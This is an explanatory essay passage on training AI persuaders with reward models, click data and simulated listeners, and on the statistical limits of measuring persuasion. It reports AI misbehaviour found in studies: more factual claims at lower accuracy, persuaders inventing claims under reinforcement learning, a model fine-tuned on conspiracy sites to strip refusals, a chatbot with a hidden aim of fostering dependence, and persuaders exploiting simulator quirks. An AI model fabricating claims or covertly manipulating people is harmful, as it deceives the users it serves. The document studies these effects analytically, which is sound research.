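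*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) tested predictors for conversations about giving to charity. The predictors did better than chance at predicting how much people donated and whether they changed their minds, but not whether they agreed to donate. The successful predictions don't show whether a predictor had learned which messages raise donations or which people are generous.

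Predicting the change in attitude instead of the final attitude doesn't remove the problem, because some people's attitudes can change more than others'. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A reward model could therefore predict change fairly well just by identifying who initially disagreed.

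Reward model 1 would do no harm in training. Its score is the same whichever reply the chatbot writes, so it drops out just as Y(0) did. A reward model does harm when the reply contains information about the listener that the model's other inputs lack. Suppose the chatbot is given each listener's starting attitude but the reward model isn't, and the chatbot often tells supporters, "As you already back this policy". The reward model will learn that these words come before high final attitudes, and training will then encourage the chatbot to say them to everyone. More conversations of the same kind would only reinforce this error. The remedy is to give the reward model everything about the listener that influenced the chatbot's choice of reply.

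### Comparing replies at the same point

A trainer can avoid much of this trouble by comparing only replies to the same person at the same moment. Suppose a reward model's score is the true average plus two errors, where *u* depends only on the situation and *v* also depends on the reply:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]+u(s)+v(s,a)$$

The error *u* cancels when we subtract one reply's score from another's in the same situation. Reward model 2 in the table has large *u* errors, −10 for supporters and +10 for opponents, but they don't affect its rankings. The error *v* doesn't cancel, so a reward model that overrates long replies, or replies full of statistics, will also overrate them in a side-by-side comparison.

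The simplest way to use such comparisons is to have the chatbot write several candidate replies and send the one with the highest score. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true average effects, and ρ the correlation between those effects and the scores. If both follow bell curves, the expected gain over sending a random candidate is

$$\text{gain}=m_k\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where *m* depends on the number of candidates, *k*, and is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If σ is 1 point and ρ is 0.3, choosing from 12 candidates gains about half a point at that turn. Going from 12 candidates to 20 increases the gain by only 15%, so a better reward model or more varied candidates would usually matter more.

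### One final rating for many replies

A conversation has many replies but ends with one measurement. To handle this in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, and used every partial conversation as a training example, according to their supplement. The target was always the "overall persuasive impact at conversation end". The reward model made a prediction at every turn, although listeners had reported their attitudes only before and after the whole conversation.

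A series of such predictions divides the credit between turns. In the earlier example, people who concede a point end at 60 on average and people who don't end at 40. Before the chatbot chooses between A and B, the expected final attitude is 51. After it sends reply A, which persuades 60% of people to concede, the expected attitude is 52. If the listener then concedes, it rises to 60. Reply A is credited with only 1 point of the 9-point rise, which is its advantage. The other 8 come from learning that this listener was one of those who concede. If the listener hadn't conceded, the prediction would have fallen by 12, but reply A's advantage would still have been 1 point.

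Cutting up 56,283 conversations of about seven turns each produces roughly 400,000 partial conversations but no additional outcomes. If Ben's final rating is 5 points too high because he slipped with the slider, all of his partial conversations have the same 5-point error.

A reply's score also depends on which chatbot writes the rest of the conversation. The training data came from chatbots of very different quality, and the same chatbot wrote every reply within a conversation. A reply that resembles a strong persuader's may therefore get a high score partly because strong replies usually followed it. The reward model's input includes the earlier replies, which often show how good the chatbot is, so this error should be smaller in later turns than in the first.

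Assigning credit would be easier if listeners reported their attitudes after each reply. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes a simulated listener's belief separately from the visible conversation and rewards the persuader for each change. Farid can't report his attitude separately from his conversation. Asking him for a rating after every message would interrupt the discussion and might alter his later answers.

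The score also depends on when listeners give their final rating. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from their more recent experiments, five to ten months after those listeners had talked to a chatbot. Among those who replied, the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reward model that learns from ratings taken minutes after a conversation can't distinguish a reply with a lasting effect from one whose effect soon disappears.

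### Choosing the best of 12 replies

The 2025 experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The first of three studies supplied the training data, and the other two tested the results on new people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained GPT-4o as the reward model to predict the final persuasive impact, the listener's next message, whether the listener gave the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the listener rated the conversation. They added the last three tasks to stop it from memorising the training data.

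The count of 56,283 training conversations probably includes some neutral control chats, because the supplement lists only 47,799 persuasive conversations with a recorded outcome in the first study. In about half of the persuasive conversations, the chatbot was given the listener's starting attitude and reasons for it. The reward model received the same information for those conversations, which helps prevent the mistake in the "As you already back this policy" example.

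After each message from the listener, a chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and the reward model chose which one to send. The researchers also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. The table shows how much each method added to the average persuasive effect.

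| Method | Chatbots | Effect without it (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies | Two open Llama models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Two open Llama models | 7.3 | +0.26 (p = 0.23) |
| Reward model chooses replies | Developers' own models, both studies | 9.8 | +0.63 |

When the reward model chose its replies, the smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results were less consistent for developers' models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, where the effect changed by −0.08 points in the second study and +0.80 in the third.

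These gains can't come from recognising receptive listeners, because people were randomly assigned to receive replies chosen with or without the reward model. Uneven dropout could still have biased the comparison. With the developers' models in the second study, 4.1% of people gave no final rating when the reward model chose replies, against 2.8% when it didn't. When Hackenburg and colleagues filled in missing ratings with people's starting attitudes, their main results stayed substantively the same.

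The formula for the gain suggests why developers' models benefited less. The researchers think these models may write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. All the candidates at a given turn also came from the same instructions, such as to tell stories or to cite evidence, so the reward model could choose a better story but couldn't replace a story with evidence.

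The method used the reward model to select replies, not to train the chatbots to produce high-scoring replies more often, as reinforcement learning would. Each chatbot wrote several replies as it normally would, and the reward model discarded all but one. This limits the effect of a faulty score, which can only change which of those replies is used.

### Why did imitation add so little?

To choose conversations to imitate, Hackenburg and colleagues first excluded conversations with six of the weaker chatbots. They then predicted each remaining listener's final attitude from the starting attitude, the issue, demographic details and several other answers. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual attitude exceeded the prediction by the most, rather than those in which ratings rose most.

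This avoids choosing people just because they already liked the policy. But the gap between the actual and predicted attitudes still includes slips with the slider, letters from landlords and how easily that particular person changes their mind, as well as the quality of the conversation. We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, as in our earlier example, and conversations differ in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top quarter will then beat their predictions by about 17 points on average. Their conversations will be better than average by only

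$$1.27\times\frac{2^2}{13.4}\approx 0.4\ \text{points}$$

where 1.27 is how many standard deviations the top quarter of a bell curve lies above the mean on average. Even a perfect imitator would gain just 0.4 points. The reported gain of 0.26 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so it fits this estimate well.

More conversations wouldn't raise that 0.4, because the top quarter of a million conversations is no better on average than the top quarter of ten thousand. The reward model was trained on the same noisy outcomes, but more data makes its averages more exact, and it can apply them at every turn.

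Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o had written about three-quarters of the eligible conversations, and it was a stronger persuader than the smaller Llama model, so imitating even a random sample of them might have helped the Llama model. The comparison was also uneven, because the chatbots that hadn't learned by imitation received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, while the imitators received none. Some of the instructions helped and others hurt, so this difference could have hidden a gain or created one. A model trained on randomly chosen conversations would have shown how much the selection contributed, but the experiment didn't include one.

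### More claims, less accuracy

When the reward model chose replies for the Llama models, they made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate every claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

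A reward based on listeners' attitudes does little to discourage false claims, because a false claim lowers the reward only if it makes the listener less convinced. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' impression that the persuader had lied.

This doesn't mean that inaccurate claims made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence in the 2025 experiments, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. More likely, the reward model favoured replies with more claims, and the additional claims were less reliable.

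Reinforcement learning can take this much further. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned rewards for shifting the beliefs of simulated listeners. When the listeners were stubborn, the models went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

### Training on Facebook clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained by reinforcement learning on real people's responses to suggest new wordings for advertisers' texts. Its reward model learned from the *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click.

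Clicks partly avoid the missing comparison, because a person who never sees an advertisement can't click on it. Y(0) is therefore 0, as it was for the sum 17 × 24, and every click is an effect of showing the advertisement. Attitudes exist whether or not anyone tries to change them, and purchases are similar because a customer might have bought the product anyway. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. But a click doesn't show that the wording mattered, because the same person might have clicked on a different version.

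To compare wordings, Meta used the fact that advertisers often run several versions of an advertisement that differ only in the main text. This produced about 7 million pairs, with at least 2,000 views for each text. The reward model learned to give the text with the higher click rate the higher score, using the formula

$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so the appeal of a shared picture or product cancels out, as *u* did above. The team also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate separately, and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

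Pooling thousands of views makes each outcome much less noisy than one person's attitude, but some noise remains. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. With 2,000 views each, the better text will get the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time, and with 20,000 views each, about 87%. Some of the pairs must therefore be labeled with the wrong winner, which may partly explain why the finished reward model picked the winner in only 57% of new pairs.

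Another source of error wouldn't shrink with more views. Meta's system adjusts delivery to find the version that engages people most, rather than showing the versions at random. If it shows one text to people who click more often, the reward model will wrongly attribute their extra clicks to the text.

The team then trained the language model with *proximal policy optimization*, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. The scores kept rising, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, because training was rewarding texts that the reward model mistakenly scored too highly. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to decide when to stop.

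In the final test, 34,849 advertisers received either AdLlama or an older model trained only by imitation. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval for that increase ran from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, rather than from better wording.

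### Pairs made from single readers

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also trained a model on pairs of texts, but with far less information about each text. They used a collection of arguments that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Each record contains one reader's agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim if one reader's change exceeded the other's by more than 2 points, and labelled the argument with the larger change as the winner.

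Each pair therefore compares two different people. If Ana rises by 3 points after one argument and Ben doesn't move after another, Ana's argument counts as the better one, even though she might have risen just as much after Ben's. Requiring a large gap between their changes doesn't solve this, because of regression to the mean.

The researchers trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome its remaining refusals to write persuasive texts, then trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's collection. Finally, they trained it on the pairs without a separate reward model, using a method that makes winning texts more probable than losing ones. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these stages, texts from GPT-4 or neutral texts, on ten political questions.

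| Texts from | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitating arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after training on pairs | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitating arguments helped by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006), while training on the pairs added only 0.03 (p = 0.81). Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the collection through imitation, since both stages used the same data. Noisy pairs could also explain the result. But with about 175 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a benefit from the pairs of about 0.2 standard deviations, two-thirds as large as the benefit from imitation.

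The gain from imitation doesn't contradict the small effect in the 2025 experiments, where the models had already learned to hold ordinary conversations before they imitated persuasive ones. The gain here was measured against a model that had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so learning from any collection of competent arguments might have helped.

### Were the chatbots that beat experts trained on attitudes?

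The chatbots that out-persuaded championship debaters in the 2026 experiments seem not to have been trained on attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models from major developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and report no such training. Developers don't fully disclose how they train these models, so we can't rule out that some of their training affected how persuasive they are.

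Measured attitudes did influence the chatbots' instructions. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade by providing information because that strategy had worked best of the eight tested in the 2025 experiments. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That 2.3-point gain is about as large as the one the reward model gave the Llama models. The researchers found it by averaging over thousands of conversations for each strategy, without scoring individual replies.

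The researchers also used outcomes to find better human persuaders, in a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Those who reached the main experiment had each held about 13 conversations, so they were selected on their average results rather than on single successes. They then had an average effect of 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people chosen at random, but they also had more practice and were paid more.

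Feedback on single conversations helped less. After losing to the chatbots, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each earlier listener's views had shifted and what the AI would have written in the debater's place. They began to make more factual claims, but their average effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Each debater had about 20 earlier conversations to learn from. With the noise in our example, a debater who had used one tactic in ten of them and another in the other ten would estimate the difference between the tactics with a standard error of 6 points.

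A reward model could pool the records of all the debaters and chatbots. The researchers have released only 24 example transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because others could use transcripts labelled with outcomes to train persuasive models. The full set contains 18,978 conversations, about a third as many as the 2025 reward model was trained on.

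## Do simulated listeners remove the problem?

A language model can play the listener, and unlike Ana, that listener can be returned to any earlier point in the conversation by deleting everything said since. Developers can therefore train a persuader the way they train models to do sums, by having it try the same task repeatedly from the same starting point.

### Four attempts at the same task

A widely used method of this kind is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. Like the method in the earlier arithmetic example, it compares several attempts at one task, but it also takes account of how widely their rewards vary. If attempt *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

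$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

where *R̄* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. If one of four attempts at 17 × 24 is right, it now scores +1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58, instead of +1 and −⅓. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and training learns nothing from the group.

Including the attempt's own reward in the mean does no harm, even though a baseline must not depend on the action. With four attempts, subtracting the group's mean gives exactly three-quarters of the result of subtracting the mean of the other three. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because a group whose rewards differ by 1 point then counts as much as a group whose rewards differ by 20.

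A trainer using human listeners would have to fill each group with different people, so the scores within a group would mostly reflect who the listeners were, as with Farid's 38 and Chloe's 74.

### A listener that can be reset

A simulated listener has the properties that made Holland's lamp easy to study. The model doesn't change between uses, deleting a conversation removes every trace of it, and a trainer can make as many identical copies as needed.

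Suppose a simulated Farid reports 24 after a neutral control chat. The trainer returns him to the start four times, and the chatbot tries a different argument each time.

| Attempt | Final attitude | Final attitude minus the group's mean | Individual effect | Individual effect minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | +9 | +14 | +9 |
| 2 | 30 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| 3 | 26 | −3 | +2 | −3 |
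| 4 | 22 | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Mean | 29 | 0 | +5 | 0 |

The third and fifth columns are identical because the same 24 is subtracted from every attempt. Y(0) therefore cancels exactly within a group of four, whereas with human listeners it cancels only on average over many conversations. The trainer doesn't need the control chat to decide which argument to reinforce. However, the control chat does show that the fourth argument moved this listener away from the policy, which the trainer couldn't observe with a human listener.

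Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same argument might leave the simulated Farid at 38 on one run and 33 on the next. The trainer can fix the random numbers to make a run repeatable, or run the simulation a hundred times and average the results.

### Reading a listener's belief after every reply

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a persuader trained in this way. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tries to persuade a larger one, Qwen3-14B, which plays a person with a hidden profile. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. His profile instructs the listener model to attack the statistics behind the new protocol and to become more resistant if the change seems administratively motivated. It also gives him a secret fear that the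 change will reopen a review of two complications. The persuader has no access to this profile and has to discover his concerns by asking.

After each of the listener's replies, a program copies the conversation and adds three yes/no questions to the copy: whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The program reads the probabilities that the listener model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then discards the copy so that the questions can't affect the rest of the conversation.

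For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average over the three questions is the probed belief *B*, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for the reply at turn *t* is

$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

A reply that raises the probed belief from −0.9 to 0.3 gets a reward of 0.6. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the last belief and the first, so the persuader can't increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation. The first belief is the same for all four attempts at a scenario, so it cancels within the group, as the simulated Farid's 24 did.

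Training also rewards the persuader based on the listener's final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and adds a score from another model for the persuader's strategy. On 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the strongest version trained only on rewards at the end of the conversation and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training. The probes seem to help partly by distinguishing between attempts that end the same way. With end rewards only, 21% of groups had four identical rewards, so the persuader learned nothing from them. With the probes, that share was 10%, and the probed beliefs still differed between attempts in most of those groups. Each version had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the gap.

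When the researchers doubled the weight on the probes, the best resulting persuader moved the listener's probed belief just as far but won full acceptance less often, in only 30.0% of scenarios. Asking about the listener's concerns raised the probed belief most. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, helped acceptance most and the probed belief least. So rewarding one measure of persuasion can lower another, even when a trainer can observe everything about the listener.

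The researchers tested whether the persuader's skill transferred to other listeners, but these were also language models. On 60 of the scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 52% from the model it had trained against. The results also depended on which model played a given kind of person. Listeners whose profile tied their position to their sense of identity accepted in 80% of cases when GPT-5.6 Luna played them and in 30% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

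Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained a persuader against a model. They drew on *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic theory about how an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They rewarded a small Llama model for how favourable a larger Llama model's final stance was, minus the value expected from the larger model's starting belief. The trained model became more persuasive, including against other listener models. Forty-five people read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but the persuader didn't try to persuade them.

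### Whose missing answer does a simulator supply?

Resetting the simulated Farid shows what the simulation would have reported without the argument. We can treat that report as the real Farid's Y(0) only if we assume he would respond as the simulation does. Holland called this a scientific solution, in which we use an untestable assumption to fill in the missing outcome.

If the real Farid has the conversation, we can compare his answer of 38 with the simulator's prediction, but we can't check its prediction of what he would have said without the conversation. As with people's own imagined answers, a control group lets us check only the average of these predictions, where errors about individuals can cancel.

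Training can work despite these errors, because the model only has to learn which replies have larger average effects. A simulator could be wrong about every individual and still be useful for training, as long as it ranks replies in the same order as an experiment on people would. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning people to different replies and comparing the averages with the simulator's. Most of the evidence on simulated people is about whether they give the same answers as real people, which is easier to test.

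### How closely do models imitate people?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a *digital twin* of each of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.734 without any information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a chatbot trained by talking to twins would encounter too few unusual listeners.

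*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a simulator can look accurate while capturing little about any individual. In four survey datasets, predicting the average person's answer for everybody beat the language models. When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around each question's average was stable, so the models didn't fail because individual answers are mostly noise. Most of the stable variation reflected a person's views on the particular question. The model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific variation overall, and about a quarter on questions about support for policies. Training two models on people's answers made them worse at recovering it.

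For persuasion, a trainer can partly overcome this weakness by telling the simulated listener what the real person thought beforehand, so that the simulator has to predict how an argument would change that attitude. But Peng and colleagues found that a default option strongly influenced their twins in a well-known experiment and not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the first. A simulated listener could likewise be persuaded by a famous technique because its training data describes the technique as effective.

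Models can predict changes in belief to some extent. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Models' predictions of each person's change correlated with the recorded change at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. As with reward models, a model that can predict who will change may still be unable to rank replies.

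*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closer to testing how replies rank. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. The models disagreed with the real posters in 41% to 46% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Some of that disagreement may be due to flaws in the deltas as a measure, since a poster may never have read the reply that didn't earn one.

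More seriously, one of the patterns was reversed for the models. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more likely to earn a delta from people but less likely to persuade the models. If the wording itself caused this, training against these models would teach a chatbot to repeat the listener's words, when people respond better to new ones. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. A persuader that succeeds against a second model may therefore be exploiting a weakness that both models share, so the transfer tests described above are weak evidence about human listeners.

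### Can a better design fix the listener?

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated listeners with a deliberately useless persuader. At every turn it repeated one sentence stating that the proposition under discussion was true, or that it was false. This persuader outranked four of the five leading models in the comparison when an ordinary language model played the listener, and all five when the listener model also had a written outline of how the listener's beliefs fitted together.

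The researchers then built a listener that stores its beliefs as numbers and adjusts them by explicit rules after each argument. Against this listener, the useless persuader came last. A language model judge rated the new listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary simulated listener's. But the two simulators had nearly the same average error when compared with the beliefs of particular people, 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for the ordinary one. The new design clearly stops empty repetition from persuading the listener, but there is much less evidence that it predicts which arguments work on people.

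Another approach is to give the listener an equation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play a court deciding criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. One of their rules comes from the economist David Grether. When the only possibilities are guilt and innocence, it amounts to

$$\text{new odds of guilt}=(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}\times(\text{old odds of guilt})^{\alpha}$$

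where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence. Suppose the court starts with odds of 1 to 2, a 33% chance of guilt, and hears testimony of strength 4. Under Bayes' rule the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. With a β of ½, which represents someone who underreacts to evidence, they become even, or 50%. The same testimony moves one listener by 33 points and the other by 17. Both effects are exact, but the equation doesn't tell us which listener is more like Farid.

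Training small models to follow such rules reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings they hadn't trained on, but those errors were measured against the equation's answer, not a person's. A more useful result may be that persuaders trained against several kinds of listener produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against listeners following Bayes' rule, even when the new listener was GPT-5-mini. Training against varied listeners makes it harder for a persuader to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one, but it doesn't stop the persuader from exploiting a quirk they all share.

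### What does training do with a simulator's errors?

The case for simulated listeners is that they remove most of the noise, because each one can hear two replies from the same starting point. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 2 points on average, and the difference varies between listeners with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then 25 listeners are enough to make the average difference twice its standard error, whereas the best comparison in our earlier example needed 720 people. Simulated listeners can also provide a reward after every reply, and a trainer can test a manipulative argument on them without manipulating anyone.

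The case against simulated listeners is that running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's responses, not of people's. If people would prefer B but the simulator picks A, a million simulated conversations will only make the trainer more confident in the wrong answer. A reward model with a systematic error has the same problem, but it is at least trained on people's recorded outcomes.

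Training also favors the replies that a simulator overrates. Suppose the true average effects of replies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulator's errors about them have a standard deviation of 2. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the reply with the highest simulated effect out of 12 will look 3.6 points better than average but will be only 0.7 points better. The best of 1,000 will look 7.2 points better and will be 1.4 points better. Searching more replies still helps, but four-fifths of the apparent gain is error. If the simulator greatly overrates a few replies, as ordinary simulated listeners did with bare repetition, a longer search will mostly find those replies, and the real gain could disappear.

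### Have people met a persuader trained this way?

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test, though a small one. The researchers trained two persuaders to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children. One learned only from conversations that GPT-3.5 generated. The other learned from real conversations and from altered versions in which the persuader tried something else partway through and a model wrote the rest. Both learned from these fixed collections, without practising on a listener that a program kept resetting. The researchers tested them on simulated donors and on 15 people, who could donate up to $2 and keep the rest.

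| Persuader | Average donation from simulated donors | Average donation from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions | $0.40 | $0.51 |
| Trained on invented conversations | $0.64 | $0.52 |
| Trained on real conversations and invented versions | $0.85 | $0.57 |

The best persuader's lead over GPT-3.5 was 45 cents with simulated donors and 6 cents with people. The simulator's errors may not explain the whole difference, because half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, and Hong and colleagues think fewer of the people were. The human result is also very uncertain, since even if each persuader had 45 conversations, the standard error of the 6-cent lead would be about 13 cents.

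A much larger comparison comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *MADS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sell insurance by having it imitate conversations with simulated customers, whose personalities they varied using attributes such as star signs. With real customers, 2.24% of the model's conversations led to a conversion, compared with 1.83% for an older system. The data cover 80,000 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Li and colleagues don't describe assigning customers at random, and the two systems differed in more than their training. Customers may have preferred talking to the new system because it handled speech directly, while the older one wrote text for a separate program to read aloud.

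No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a large group of people to talk either to a persuader trained by reinforcement learning on simulated listeners or to the same model before that training. Moore and colleagues list testing such persuaders on people as future work. However many simulated conversations the training used, the trial would compare only two persuaders, and with the noise in our example, about 720 people would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points between them.

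## How well can effects be estimated for kinds of people?

A trial with 720 people could show which of two persuaders works better on average, but the better one might owe its lead to one kind of listener. To find out, researchers estimate the *conditional average effect*, which is the average effect among people who share recorded characteristics, such as age or starting attitude. If *x* stands for those characteristics, it is

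$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[\tau_i\mid X_i=x]=\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)$$

Here μ₁(*x*) and μ₀(*x*) are the mean attitudes that people with characteristics *x* would report with and without the conversation. A randomised experiment identifies both means, and therefore their difference, because random assignment does not depend on people's characteristics. Among people of the same age, for example, the conversation group and the control group differ only by chance before the conversation.

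### An average for people like Ana

Many researchers call these estimates "individual treatment effects". In *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, Vegetabile (2021) objects that they are not necessarily individual. In his main example, each person has one recorded trait and one unrecorded trait, and the individual effect is 1 plus the sum of the two. If people with a high recorded value tend to have a low unrecorded one, the two can offset each other, making the average effect exactly 1 at every recorded value. A researcher with unlimited data would then find that the treatment works equally well for every kind of person, even though it would harm about 36% of people with the spreads Vegetabile chose for the traits.

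Ana also belongs to many kinds at once. The average effect might be 11 points among people of her age and 5 points among people with her starting attitude. Both averages could be correct even though neither equals her own effect of 12 points. The "effect for someone like Ana" depends on which of her traits the researcher recorded.

A conditional average, like the average over everybody, doesn't show how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, imagine two groups of patients. A treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in both groups, but it kills nobody in one and 30% of patients in the other.

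Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, propose a measurable stand-in for the share of people who benefit. They estimate how often a treated person does better than a different, untreated person of the same kind. The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose the conversation raises everyone's attitude by exactly 8 points, and attitudes among people of the same kind have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, as in our earlier example. Everyone benefits, but the treated person will report the higher attitude in only 66% of pairs. Parnas and colleagues prove that the two quantities agree if the recorded traits include everything that could make a treated person do better or worse than an untreated one, but researchers can rarely be sure that they do.

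### How much do recorded traits reveal?

Suppose individual effects follow a bell curve with an average of 8 points and a standard deviation of 12, and recorded traits explain 10% of their variance. The variance is 144, and the traits account for 14.4 of it. Conditional average effects therefore have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the square root of 14.4. Among people of any one kind, individual effects still have a standard deviation of 11.4 points, only slightly less than the 12 points in the whole population.

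| Average effect for this kind of person | Share of them moved away from the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points (two standard deviations below the mean) | 49% |
| 8 points | 24% |
| 15.6 points (two standard deviations above the mean) | 9% |

If we knew nothing about a listener, we would put the chance that the chatbot moved them away from the policy at 25%. Knowing all the recorded traits of a typical listener changes that to 24%. Fewer than 2% of people belong to a kind that moves away on average, so nearly all of those who move away belong to kinds that move towards the policy on average.

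The 12-point standard deviation of individual effects and the 10% of their variance explained by traits are assumptions that no experiment could measure. A large experiment could measure the 3.8-point standard deviation of the average effects across kinds. If everyone of the same kind responded identically, individual effects would also have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and nobody in a kind averaging 8 points would move away. If individual effects had a standard deviation of 24 points instead, the traits would explain 2.5% of the variance, and 37% of the people in that kind would move away. Enrolling more people makes the estimate of 3.8 more precise but doesn't help to choose between these cases. Recording more traits can help a little, because individual effects must vary at least as much as the averages across kinds do.

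### From subgroups to forests

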